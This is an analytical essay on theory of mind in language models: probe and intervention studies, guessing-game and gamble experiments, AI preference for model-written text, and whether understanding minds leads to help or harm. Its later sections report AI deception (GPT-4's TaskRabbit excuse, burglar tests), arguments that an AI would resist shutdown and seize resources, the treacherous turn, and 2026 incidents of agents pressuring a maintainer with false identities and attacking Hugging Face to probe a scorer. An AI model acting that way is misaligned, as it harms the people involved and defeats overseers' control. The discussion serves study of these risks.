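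Nikhil Prakash and colleagues (2025) tried to trace how a larger model, Llama 3 70B, gets from a story to an answer. In their simple stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the text specifies whether they can see each other. The researchers ran the model on pairs of stories, copied selected activations from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed as their explanation predicted.

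The researchers concluded that the network tags characters, containers and drinks according to the order in which they appear. When a question asks what a character believes is in a container, the network uses the tags to look back to the matching drink. If the story states that one character watched the other, the network takes a further step to bring in what the watched character did. This explanation has stronger support than a successful probe would provide, because each of its steps predicts the effect of copying a particular set of activations.

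The evidence favours a procedure over memorised answers, at least in these stories. But much of that procedure would also work for tracking who owns which coat. Only the step that handles who can see what is specific to minds, and the researchers tested it on sentences that stated this outright. Nobody knows whether a model uses the same steps when it has to infer from an email thread that a customer hasn't heard about a delay.

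### What a model infers about its user

The most important person for an assistant to model is usually its user. In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes on a chatbot version of Llama 2 to read out what the model had inferred about its user's age, gender, education and wealth. They also built a dashboard that displayed these inferences during a conversation and let users change them.

Changing an inference about a user, such as that they were young or well off, altered the chatbot's replies, so the model was using these inferences to choose what to write. The probes that read an attribute most accurately were not the best for changing the chatbot's behaviour, and the researchers trained a separate set for that purpose. For probes in general, the place where information is easiest to read may not be where the network uses it.

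These findings show that a language model can form a picture of its user without being asked to, and that the user wouldn't normally see it. They are weaker evidence that the model understands the user as an agent. Age and education are categories, and a system could learn that people in one category like shorter words without representing what any of them wants. In the hotel example, a probe might show that the assistant takes the user for a wealthy woman in her fifties, but that wouldn't show whether the assistant has considered that she may have chosen the hotel for a reason.

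A probe for the user's beliefs would come closer to showing how well a model tracks what real people believe, but it is much harder to check. In a story, the author decides what a character believes, whereas researchers would have to ask real users, who don't always know or report what they believed when they wrote a message.

### Minds, or patterns in writing about minds

People have interpreted these results in two ways. One is that language models have learned to represent, in some form, what people believe and want, because this helps them predict what people write. The other is that the models have learned how stories about beliefs usually go, and reproduce the pattern when a prompt resembles such a story.

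The internal evidence supports the first reading, since the networks separate a character's belief from the facts, and intervening on that distinction changes their answers. Ullman's alterations support the second reading, as do cases where models attribute false beliefs to characters who know the truth. Stories rarely describe a woman who leaves her keys on the table and later finds them there, so a model trained on stories would see many more searches in the wrong place than in the right one.

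Each reading could be partly true, depending on what the training text covers. Vafa and colleagues describe a model that learned to predict taxi routes in Manhattan and got almost every turn right. But the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets, and the model broke down when a trip included an unusual detour. In the same study, a model trained on random Othello games passed tests of whether it had a coherent picture of the game, while one trained on championship games failed, since random play covers far more of the possible positions. Human writing about minds is more like the taxi trips, because it covers the situations that people found worth describing. A model trained on it might track beliefs well in familiar plots and badly just outside them.

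Language models and children could get similar scores in different ways. Children learn about minds partly through pretend play, shared attention and conversations about what others want. Language models learn almost entirely from text and need far more language than children do. Two different processes can both track beliefs, but a test designed to catch children's typical mistakes may miss a model's.

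More questions of the same kind are unlikely to settle the matter, because a model with enough examples can learn the pattern behind any set of questions. A better test would combine intervention with action. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest the cooperative card game Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. To play well, a model has to track what its partner knows without being asked about it.

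Researchers could alter the model's representation of what its partner knows during play, leaving everything else unchanged. Suppose the model has already told its partner that she holds a red card, and the researchers change the representation to indicate that she doesn't know. If the model's play depends on this representation, it should give the hint again, and it should do so however the partner learned about the card. If the model changes its answer to a direct question about her knowledge but plays as before, the representation exists but doesn't affect its play. If no single change has consistent effects across situations, that would suggest the model relies on separate learned patterns. As of October 2026, van Duijn and colleagues knew of nobody who had run this experiment.

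## How language models rate humans against AI systems

A model giving a hint in Hanabi has to judge both what its partner knows and how well the partner reasons, because the hint only helps if the partner draws the right conclusion from it. Economists study this kind of judgement with a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, had language models play against imagined humans and AI systems, and concluded that advanced models consider themselves more rational than either. The guesses also fit a simpler explanation, that the models predict fairly accurately how people play.

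### Guessing two-thirds of the average

The game measures how many steps of level-k reasoning a player takes. Level-0 players guess at random and average about 50, so a level-1 player guesses two-thirds of that, or about 33. A level-2 player guesses about 22, and a level-3 player about 15. A player who continues indefinitely reaches 0, the game's equilibrium, because no other guess does better if everyone else guesses 0.

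Guessing 0 makes sense only against opponents who will also guess close to 0. If the average is 36, the winning number is 24, and a player who stopped reasoning at 22 will beat one who continued to 0.

In October 2025, Kim gave the game to 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The three prompts differed only in the opponents, who were humans, "other AI models" or "AI models like you". Each model answered each prompt 50 times, for a total of 4,200 trials, and explained its reasoning before giving its guess. Kim compared medians because some models guessed 0 in some trials and a much higher number in others, so a mean would not represent either kind of guess.

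Kim classed 21 of the models as distinguishing between the opponents. Across these 21, the median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against both kinds of AI opponent. Twelve of them typically guessed 0 against AI models, while the other nine lowered their guesses less. The table gives the median guesses of four of the 21 models, followed by those of three of the seven that didn't fit the pattern.

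| Model | Against humans | Against other AI models | Against "AI models like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 15 | 3 | 15 |

Kim calls a model self-aware if it adjusts its reasoning to the type of opponent, but says this does not mean the model is conscious. In Kim's interpretation, the 21 models rank themselves as most rational, other AI systems second and humans last. Kim warns that such models might discount what people tell them or dominate joint decisions.

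### How people actually play

Whether a guess of 20 shows a low opinion of people depends on how people play. In Rosemarie Nagel's experiments (1995), students playing in groups of 15 to 18 guessed 36.7 on average, so the winning number, two-thirds of the average, was about 24.5. A guess of 20 would have been only 4.5 too low, and a model making it would have slightly overestimated how far these students reasoned. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) reports an average of 29 among 72 students in three-player games. Two-thirds of that is about 19, so 20 would have been almost exactly right against this group.

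In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) compared five models with the participants in several earlier experiments, including Nagel's. They told each model who its opponents were and collected 50 guesses in each of 16 versions of the game. The models usually guessed lower than the people had, and the researchers concluded that the models are more sophisticated players. HSE University's press release, *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, goes further and claims that the models often play "too smart" and lose.

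But a player wins by guessing lower than the average person. Someone who guessed the average in Nagel's game would have been 12 points too high. The table compares the models' average guesses with the winning number, calculated here from the human average. The target was half the average in the first row and two-thirds of it in the others.

| Opponents | Human average | Winning number | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini Flash | Llama 4 |
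|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagel's students (half) | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Nagel's students (two-thirds) | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Audiences at game theory conferences | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

Eleven of the 20 model averages are below the winning number, as we'd expect if the models overestimated people, and nine are above it. Llama's average was too low in all four games, but Claude's was within three points of the winning number in three of them. So these figures don't support a general claim that models overestimate people in this game. The prompt also told each model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents, so a model may have been playing the part of a student instead of predicting what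 students would do.

The models distinguished between groups of people as sharply as Kim's models distinguished between people and AI. In the game, Gemini Flash guessed 24.9 on average against people with low scores on the cognitive reflection test, a short quiz whose obvious answers are wrong, and 0.4 against people with high scores. A guess near 0 can therefore be a response to any opponents who seem to reason well, and the word "AI" in Kim's prompts may have suggested little more than good reasoning.

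The models weren't perfectly rational players either. With only two players, the lower guess always wins, so a player who guesses 0 can't lose. Alekseenko and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the models' explanations, and it classified none as making this point.

### Whether the models rank themselves first

A program could pass Kim's test of self-awareness without representing itself, by guessing 20 if the prompt mentions humans and 0 if it mentions AI. The better test is whether a model plays differently against "AI models like you" than against "other AI models", and the median gap between the two was zero.

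That zero is partly a limit of the game, as Kim acknowledges, because a model that already guesses 0 can't go any lower. The means differ slightly, and 20 of the 21 models had a lower mean against models like themselves than against other AI models. GPT-4.1, for example, averaged 0.9 against models like itself and 5.1 against other AI models. Kim counts only eight models with a lower median.

The way Kim chose the 21 models also favours the ranking. Kim included a model only if its median guess was no higher against models like itself than against other AI models. This rule excluded Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, whose median guess rose from 3 against other AI models to 15 against models like itself. Between these two prompts, the medians fell by an average of 1.15 points for the 21 models, but by only about 0.45 for all 28.

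Even a real drop might occur because the words "like you" suggest that the players are alike, and not because of the model's view of itself. If all the players reason identically, a player may look for a number that equals two-thirds of itself, and only 0 does. To check this, researchers could tell a model that its opponents are identical copies of some other program. If it guessed just as low, it would be responding to the opponents' similarity to one another.

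How low a player guesses doesn't by itself show whether she ranks herself above the others. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) explains that in level-k models, every player thinks she reasons further than the others. A student who guesses 22 because she expects guesses of 33 therefore places herself above her classmates in the same sense that GPT-5 places itself above humans. A model that guesses 0 because it expects everyone else to guess 0 isn't ranking itself above them.

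People also expect AI systems to reason further than humans. The students guessed 29 on average against each other and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude, and more of them chose 0 against the models. According to Barak and Costa-Gomes, those who chose 0 mentioned the models' reasoning ability and, unexpectedly, their willingness to cooperate. Both models had guessed 50. Di Cagno and Lin (2025), in *How do individuals interact with AI advisor in strategic reasoning*, also found that people overestimated opponents who had an AI adviser. Language models could have learned this expectation from human writing, without forming any view of themselves.

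The models Kim tested seem to have overestimated other AI systems too. The 28 models' average guess against "other AI models" was about 8.6. If they had played one another, the winning number would have been about 5.8, and Claude Sonnet 4's typical guess of 9 would have beaten GPT-5's guess of 0. Much of the gap between 0 and the winning number comes from older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which averaged 47. The prompt's exact wording may also matter. Kim's results section calls the opponents "advanced AI models", but the prompts printed in the methods section leave out "advanced", which would have given the models more reason to expect strong players.

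### Expecting people to calculate

Models predict people fairly well in the guessing game, but they did worse at predicting how people choose between gambles. Many people would take a certain $4 over a 50 per cent chance of $10, for example, even though the gamble has the higher expected value (0.5 × $10 = $5). In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested models on 9,831 choices between gambles, each faced by at least 15 people.

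When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices correlated at 0.94 with the rule "choose the higher expected value", while people's actual choices correlated at only 0.48. The predictions correlated moderately with the actual choices, at 0.61. Llama 3 8B, the smallest of the five models, followed the rule least closely. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4-Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities altogether.

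Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o what monkeys would choose. Its predictions for monkeys were less rational than its predictions for people, and closer to what people had actually chosen. The researchers suggest that models may overestimate how rational people are because editing removes many errors from the books and articles used in training.

In a second experiment, the models saw which of several sets of objects a person had chosen and judged what that person liked. GPT-4o's judgements correlated at 0.97 with those of human participants, who had also interpreted the choices as if the person were rational. The models' judgements therefore matched people's expectations of one another, even though these expectations poorly predict how people choose between gambles.

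This could lead an AI assistant to misread its user. Suppose she pays £20 to insure a £60 kettle that has a 10 per cent chance of breaking, so the insurance is worth £6 on average. She may simply dislike risk, or have said yes because the salesperson asked. An assistant that assumes she did the calculation will instead conclude, as a friend might, that a broken kettle would cost her far more than £60, perhaps because she runs a tea stall.

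A model can overestimate people and still rank them below AI systems. GPT-4o, for example, predicted that people would follow expected value far more closely than they do, but in the guessing game it predicted that AI models would reason further than humans.

Models can be right about people in the guessing game and wrong about them in the gambles, perhaps also because the two tasks lead them to use different information. The guessing game is a standard example in economics, and descriptions of it often mention that people stop after a step or two of reasoning, so a model can draw on what it has read about human players. It is unlikely to have read about thousands of obscure gambles. When it reasons step by step about one, it probably calculates the expected value, as is standard in textbooks, and then predicts that people will choose the option with the higher value.

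### Preferring text that models wrote

A model could also disadvantage humans without judging their reasoning. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, adapted a method from studies of hiring discrimination, in which employers receive identical applications under different names. They gave models two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a language model, and asked the models to choose between them as if they described different items. The items were 109 products from a shopping site, 100 scientific papers and 250 films.

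The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three open-weight models. They showed each pair in both orders because some models tend to choose the first option. GPT-4, for example, chose the first film 73 per cent of the time. Swapping the order prevents this bias from favouring either writer, but the bias can still hide part of a preference. A model that always chose the first option would choose each writer half the time, even if it would otherwise prefer one of them.

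People may also prefer a model's descriptions because they are better written. To check this, the researchers asked people to choose between the same descriptions without knowing who wrote them. The table shows how often people and models chose the item that GPT-4 described.

| Item | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% |
| Scientific papers | 61% | 78% |
| Films | 58% | 70% |

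The gap between people and models is largest for products, where people preferred the human's description and models strongly preferred GPT-4's. When GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, the models' preference for them was weaker, at 66 per cent for products, and about the same as people's for films. The human comparison is weak because it relied on only 13 research assistants, six for each type of item. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes the evidence of discrimination as clear for products but inconclusive for scientific papers, because models may write more persuasive abstracts.

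The tests didn't tell the models who had written each description, so the models may have responded to a style that language models share. Laurito and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which a model's prose makes the thing it describes seem better. They add that some of the effect may come from familiar social biases, if human writing contains clues to the writer's class or nationality and a model's prose does not.

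Telling a model who wrote a text may have a different effect. In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) had 556 people and 13 models judge passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one small incident in many styles, alongside versions by GPT-4. Some judged the passages blind, and others saw labels naming the author. Both the people and the models preferred human writers. A model might therefore favour GPT-4's style in an advertisement and still favour a literary passage labelled as human, so it is hard to say that the model has a single attitude towards humans.

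A model's preference for a writing style could harm people even if the model has no attitude towards humans. Suppose an AI agent chooses between two couriers with the same experience, one of whom wrote her own profile while the other had a chatbot write his. If the agent favours his because of the prose, she loses the job. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of avoiding this disadvantage a "gate tax", since people may have to pay for a good language model to compete fairly.

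### Reasoning ability and moral standing

How well a model expects people to reason doesn't determine how much it should rely on their decisions. In the hotel example, an assistant that thought people reasoned poorly might overestimate how likely the user is to make a mistake and change her booking without asking. But a good decision depends mainly on what she knows about her own trip. She might guess 50 in the guessing game and still know that she has to be at a wedding in the original hotel.

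Overestimating people also creates a risk. If an assistant assumes that a user has weighed every detail of a purchase, it may treat her quick "yes" as a considered decision when she has only read the price.

A model's expectations about reasoning are even weaker evidence of whether it thinks people's interests matter. Most adults would expect to beat a toddler in the guessing game but would still rescue the toddler first. The guessing game and the gambles concern what Gray and colleagues called Agency, whereas reluctance to harm someone correlated mainly with Experience in their survey.

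Researchers could give models a version of that survey and ask whether a courier or a chatbot is more capable of feeling pain. The answers would show how a model describes humans and AI systems, but they might only reflect how its developers trained it to answer questions about machine feelings. Its choices would be better evidence of how much weight it gives each of them. For example, a model managing a delivery might have to choose between making a courier wait in the rain outside a locked depot for an hour and making a software agent wait on an open connection for the same time. If it considered only the effect on the delivery, it would be giving the courier's discomfort no weight, even if it had just answered that she can feel the cold and the software can't.

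## Whether awareness of human minds comes before help or harm

An AI system can represent a courier as feeling cold and still give her discomfort no weight. People often assume that a system can't help or harm humans until it is aware that they have minds, and that this awareness determines which it does.

Here, a system counts as aware of human minds if it represents people as having beliefs or desires and uses those representations when it chooses what to do. It does not have to be conscious.

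### Four cases in one building

Suppose software runs the heating in a block of flats where an elderly tenant lives alone on the top floor. The table describes four versions of the software.

| | Helps her | Harms her |
|---|---|---|
| Not aware of minds | Follows a fixed schedule that keeps her flat at 20 degrees through a cold spell | Turns off the heating wherever a motion sensor records nothing for six hours, including when she is ill in bed |
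| Aware of minds | Infers that she thinks her radiator is broken, and tells her that the valve is only closed | Infers that she dreads the cold, and cuts her heating so that she will give up a cheap lease |

The two versions that are not aware of minds are counterexamples to the claims that harm and help require awareness. Someone could defend those claims by limiting them to what a system does to a person on purpose. The narrower claims are more plausible, but mostly by definition, since a system can't aim at what is good or bad for the tenant without representing something about her. They are also less useful to the tenant, because she gets just as cold when the harm is unintended.

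The two versions that are aware of minds could have exactly the same model of the tenant, and differ only in what they use it for. A simple formula shows how the two things come apart:

value of an action = benefit to the task + w × effect on the person

The effect is the system's estimate of how much better or worse off the action makes her, and w is the weight the system gives that estimate. Suppose turning off her heating saves fuel worth 3 points and harms her by 10 points. Turning it off is then worth 3 − 10w, and leaving it on is worth 0. If w is 1, turning it off is worth −7, so the system leaves it on. If w is 0, turning it off is worth 3, so the system turns it off. If w is −1, turning it off is worth 13, and the system would turn it off even if that wasted a little fuel.

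If the system isn't aware of her at all, it puts the effect on her at 0, so it turns the heating off whatever w is. Making it aware of the harm would protect her if w is 1, change nothing if w is 0, and give it an extra reason to hurt her if w is −1. Awareness can therefore matter a great deal, but whether it helps or harms her depends on w.

Real systems are more complicated than this. Awareness can also change the benefit to the task, because people react to what a system does. Software that gives the tenant's comfort no weight might still predict that she will complain to the council if it turns off her heating. It might then leave the heating on, or turn it off and falsely tell her that the boiler has failed.

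### Indifference and hostility

A system with a weight of zero is indifferent to people, and one with a negative weight is hostile to them. The best-known arguments that AI could be dangerous concern indifference. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined an AI that could rearrange matter on a large scale. He wrote that it "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but that people are made of atoms it can use for something else. In a later exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, he gave the example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would make fewer paperclips if it left people alive than if it used them as material. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", though he found some of Yudkowsky's other premises too full of jargon to judge.

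Omohundro (2008) made a similar argument about a robot built to play chess. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more space, time, energy and matter, so a powerful system has a reason to acquire them. If its only goal is to win at chess, harm to people doesn't count against a plan for getting more computers. He concluded that, unless its designers were very careful, the robot would try to acquire resources "without regard for anyone else's safety".

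The argument applies to a system that is very capable and would pursue its goal without limits. It doesn't show that any particular system is like this, but if one were, it could do enormous harm without representing any human beliefs.

A model of people would also help with other behaviour that Omohundro predicted. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he argued that the chess robot would resist being turned off, because a robot that is off wins no more games. It could resist more effectively if it could predict when an engineer will reach for the plug and what might persuade her not to. The robot's indifference to people would then come first and give it a reason to learn how they think, which reverses the order people usually assume.

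Hostility, such as spite or revenge, is different because it requires a system to represent someone who can suffer or whose plans it can ruin. A heat-seeking missile isn't hostile to the pilot in this sense, though the people who launched it may be. A system can also harm someone deliberately without being hostile. The software that turns off the tenant's heating to force her out of her flat might have the lease as its only goal. It would then have no reason to interfere with her heating once she signed, whereas hostile software would have a reason to keep harming her even after she moved.

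### What deception requires

Some ways of harming people do require a model of their minds. The clearest is deception, traditionally defined as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, 2008). Carson's *Lying, deception, and related concepts* gives nearly the same definition.

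A person can deceive without saying anything false, as in Kant's example of someone who packs a bag as if for a holiday in order to catch a thief. Deception also has to succeed, whereas a lie is still a lie if nobody believes it. And one can deceive anything that can have beliefs, perhaps including dogs, but one can lie only to something one takes to be a person. On this account, a system that regarded humans purely as mechanisms could not lie to them, although it could send them the same false sentences a liar would.

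Whether a system deceives people depends largely on whether deception must be intentional. Suppose a program that sells concert tickets tests different messages and finds that "only two seats left" increases sales. It then shows this message to everyone, including buyers for a hall with 400 empty seats. The message works because buyers believe it, but the program tracks only words and sales. Some philosophers would call this deception, because they think deception can be accidental. Many others would say that the program misleads people without deceiving them.

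The message misleads buyers whether or not the program models their beliefs. But to aim at a false belief, the program would have to represent what buyers think separately from what is true. We could test for this by adding a seating plan to the page that shows buyers the empty seats. A program that modelled their beliefs could predict that the message would no longer work and drop it, while one that had only learned from past sales would keep showing it until sales fell.

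*The Role of Cognition in Dishonest Behavior*, a review of research on humans, says that all dishonesty requires theory of mind, because a person who lies or cheats must work out what others know and expect. The ticket program suggests that this claim is too strong for machines. The claim is more convincing for deception that adapts to a particular person, such as GPT-4's excuse to the TaskRabbit worker who suspected he was talking to a robot.

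A system may also need a model of someone's beliefs to deceive her by saying nothing. The philosophers Chisholm and Feehan held that one can deceive a person by letting her go on believing something false. On their view, the parcel system's silence could count as deception if the system represents the courier's mistaken belief that she is queuing at the right entrance. A system that has never represented her beliefs has only failed to help her.

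### Infants who help and children who learn to lie

Studying children is one way to learn how a growing understanding of minds affects behaviour. In a study published in 2006, Warneken and Tomasello placed 24 infants, all 18 months old, in ten situations where an adult might need help. In one, the adult accidentally dropped a marker and reached for it, while in the control condition he threw it on the floor on purpose. Twenty-two of the infants helped at least once. In six of the ten situations, the infants helped significantly more often when the adult had a problem than in the control condition.

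The marker ended up on the floor in both conditions, so the infants seem to have responded to what the adult wanted. Most children don't pass spoken false-belief tests until about the age of four. Some experiments suggest that infants can already track false beliefs, but attempts to repeat them have had mixed results. Understanding someone's goal can be enough for simple help, but not when the person has made a mistake. If a diabetic reaches for sugar that he thinks is sweetener, a helper who considers only what he is reaching for will pass him the sugar.

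Understanding beliefs also makes new kinds of harm possible. In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015), Ding, Wellman and colleagues studied children about three years old in a hiding game. A child could keep a prize by misleading the experimenter about where it was. The researchers selected 42 children who had told the truth in all ten rounds and randomly assigned them to two kinds of training. One group learned about mental states, for example using a pencil box with unexpected contents, while the other learned about physical concepts such as quantity.

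After training about mental states, children who had never lied began to deceive the experimenter consistently, and the effect lasted for more than a month. Children in the other group were significantly less likely to lie. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*, the researchers argue that the children hadn't just memorised their lessons, because they used them to solve a new social problem.

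Random assignment makes this strong evidence that learning about minds can cause lying, though the sample was small. But the children presumably wanted the prize from the start, and they learned a way to get it. They also had no chance in the game to use the same understanding to comfort someone or correct a mistake, so the result doesn't show that the training made them worse people.

Outside the laboratory, the link is weaker and may run in both directions. Two meta-analyses from 2021 found only small associations between theory of mind and lying. In *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021) tested 97 children three times, about four months apart. Children who better understood that people want different things, or that someone may not know a fact, went on to lie more. Understanding false beliefs did not predict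 later lying. Lying in turn predicted a better understanding of how beliefs affect emotions. Ding and colleagues (2018) found that training children to deceive improved their theory of mind. Children may therefore learn about minds partly by trying to fool people, rather than having to understand minds first.

Different kinds of dishonesty can have opposite relationships with theory of mind. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* describes a study by O'Connor and Evans in which preschoolers with better theory of mind were less likely to cheat in a guessing game, but it also cites growing evidence that children with better theory of mind lie more, and more skilfully, in such games. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children*, studied 109 children aged three to five and found that understanding false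 beliefs was also related to telling lies that benefited someone else.

Researchers have linked theory of mind to popularity and prosocial behaviour, such as helping and sharing, as well as to lying (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2024). The evidence on prosocial behaviour comes mainly from a meta-analysis of 76 studies and 6,432 children (Imuta and colleagues, 2016). Children with better theory of mind behaved more prosocially, but the correlation was only 0.19, so differences in theory of mind account for less than 4 per cent (0.19 squared) of the variation in prosocial behaviour. The studies also can't show which caused which, since children who play kindly with others get more chances to learn about them.

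Children who lead bullying can be good at understanding other minds, though people often think of bullies as socially clumsy. Sutton, Smith and Swettenham (1999) gave 193 children aged seven to ten stories that tested their understanding of what characters thought and felt. The ringleaders scored higher than their followers, their victims and the children who defended the victims. Leading a group against someone probably takes some skill at judging who will laugh and who will tell a teacher. But the study compared children at one point in time, so it can't show that this skill made anyone a bully. The defenders' lower scores also show that a child can take a victim's side without being the best in the class at understanding minds.

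### Knowing what someone feels without being moved

Psychologists divide empathy into two abilities. *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions* defines cognitive empathy as the ability to infer other people's mental states, and affective empathy as being sensitive to their emotions and sharing them. Psychopathy, a set of traits that includes callousness and manipulation, is the standard example of having the first without the second. People with strong psychopathic traits are commonly thought to understand what others feel without being moved by it, which would explain how they can charm and exploit people.

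The evidence that people with psychopathy have normal cognitive empathy is mixed. *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy* tested how well prisoners could judge what people were thinking or feeling from photographs of their eyes. The prisoners' scores were almost unrelated to their overall level of psychopathy (a correlation of 0.09, not statistically significant). But *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* reports that two recent meta-analyses found deficits in both cognitive and affective empathy among people with psychopathy, and that the affective deficit was only slightly larger.

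Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure empathy. In *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits*, people with stronger psychopathic traits rated their own cognitive empathy much lower, with a correlation of −0.55 after controlling for age and gender. But the correlation was close to zero (−0.04) on a test of cognitive empathy, and −0.35 on a test of affective empathy. These people may be able to work out what others feel when asked, but seldom bother to in daily life. Their questionnaire answers could also be inaccurate.

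Manipulation doesn't seem to require unusual skill at understanding people, either. Shukla and Upadhyay (2025), in *Cold hearts and dark minds*, combined 14 studies with 5,328 participants. Machiavellianism, the tendency to be cynical and manipulative, correlated at −0.29 with affective empathy and −0.09 with cognitive empathy. So manipulative people were, if anything, slightly worse than average at understanding others, and more clearly lacked concern for them.

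The findings on psychopathy also bear on a philosophical argument that awareness determines how someone behaves. According to moral internalism, anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong has at least some motivation not to do it. If that is true, and if understanding someone's pain well enough leads to the judgement that causing it is wrong, a system that fully understood people would have some reason to treat them well. Yudkowsky's case includes the premise that moral internalism is false. Philosophers often cite psychopaths as a counterexample, but internalists can reply that psychopaths only repeat what other people call wrong. Even if internalists are right, a motivation can be too weak to affect what someone does, and they would still have to show that a machine can't understand pain without judging it bad.

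### From children to machines

Infants help adults without being able to pass a false-belief test, and some children who understand others well use that understanding to bully them. A general rule that helping requires this ability, or that understanding others prevents harm, is therefore false for humans and would need some special reason to hold for machines.

The size and direction of the effects are much less likely to carry over to AI systems. Every child in these studies had a body that could be hurt, depended on other people, and had spent years around adults who praised kindness and punished cruelty. Nearly all would also have had some affective empathy. If theory of mind goes with slightly more kindness in children, this may be because it helps them act on concerns that most of them already have. An AI system with different aims could use the same ability differently.

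A machine without feelings also need not be like a psychopath. People with psychopathic traits have their own wants, such as money, status or excitement, and a lack of affective empathy removes one restraint on pursuing them. An AI system might have neither those wants nor affective empathy, and its training might still lead it to put a user's safety first. In the formula for the tenant's heating, w can be positive whether or not anything in the system resembles a feeling.

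The value of w could also change. Ward points out that discussions of AI often assume fixed goals, while a system able to reflect on its goals might change them. Such a system could come to care about people because of what it learned about them, or it could come to care less.

### Tests and incidents involving AI

In 2024, Thilo Hagendorff published one of the first systematic tests of deception in language models. In one type of story, a burglar asks the model which room contains an expensive object. GPT-4 chose the deceptive answer about 99 per cent of the time in simple stories like this, while earlier models showed little ability to deceive. In harder stories, where the other person expects a trick, GPT-4 chose the deceptive answer about 71 per cent of the time when it reasoned step by step.

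These results are now mainly of historical interest. They are good evidence that GPT-4 could pick an answer that would create a false belief, but weak evidence that it would deceive someone who had done nothing wrong. Most people would also send a burglar to the wrong room, and would think it right to do so.

To test whether awareness changes behaviour, researchers have to vary one and measure the other. Shao and colleagues did this with language-model agents in 2024 and found that agents with better theory of mind did not necessarily cooperate better. Carauleanu and colleagues instead changed behaviour and measured awareness. Their self-other overlap training greatly reduced deception but barely affected whether the models could identify someone's false beliefs.

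A more complete experiment would vary a model's awareness and its aim separately. Researchers could strengthen or weaken the model's internal representation of a customer's beliefs, as Zhu and colleagues did with characters in stories. They could also instruct the model either to advise the customer or to sell her as much as possible. If awareness only makes the model better at pursuing its aim, a stronger representation should lead the adviser to correct more of her mistakes and the seller to exploit more of them. If awareness itself makes the model kinder, the seller should exploit fewer of them as the representation gets stronger.

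Two incidents from the summer of 2026 involved harm, or attempted harm, outside such stories. *Agency and Agents* (Mollick, 2026) recounts that the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent it was testing had used false identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting its code. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that the agents that attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July were mainly trying to understand how a test's scorer worked.

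The pressure on the maintainer relied on how people respond to one another, because invented supporters can only sway someone who cares what others think. But the agent wasn't necessarily hostile to him, since he was in the way of a task. The attack on Hugging Face is closer to what Omohundro described, because the company suffered when its computers seemed useful. Both cases involved agents without the safeguards that developers put into consumer products, so they are better evidence of what such systems may do when unrestrained than of how often an ordinary assistant would do it.

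### Whether understanding people's wishes is evidence of caring

Language models learn a great deal about what people want before anyone trains them to act as assistants. AI safety researchers disagree about whether this is reassuring. When GPT-4 was new, some argued that it was reassuring. They said that many people had expected it to be hard to build a general AI that followed human values, but that GPT-4 was a general AI that usually did what people meant.

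Others replied that this misunderstood the original worry. They had always expected a capable AI to understand human values, and thought the hard part would be getting it to care about them. The first group answered that their point was about how models behaved. They said models predicted what people intended and then did it, and could explain what it meant to be shut down without trying to prevent it.

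The sceptics then argued that good behaviour from a weak system is poor evidence about a strong one. They relied on Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes a "treacherous turn", when a system that behaved well while weak stops doing so once it is powerful. The system could have been pretending all along, but the turn can also happen without pretence. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can only do this in ordinary ways. Later it becomes clever enough to realise that it could make him happy by putting electrodes in his brain. Its goal stays the same throughout, and was never one its designers would have wanted.

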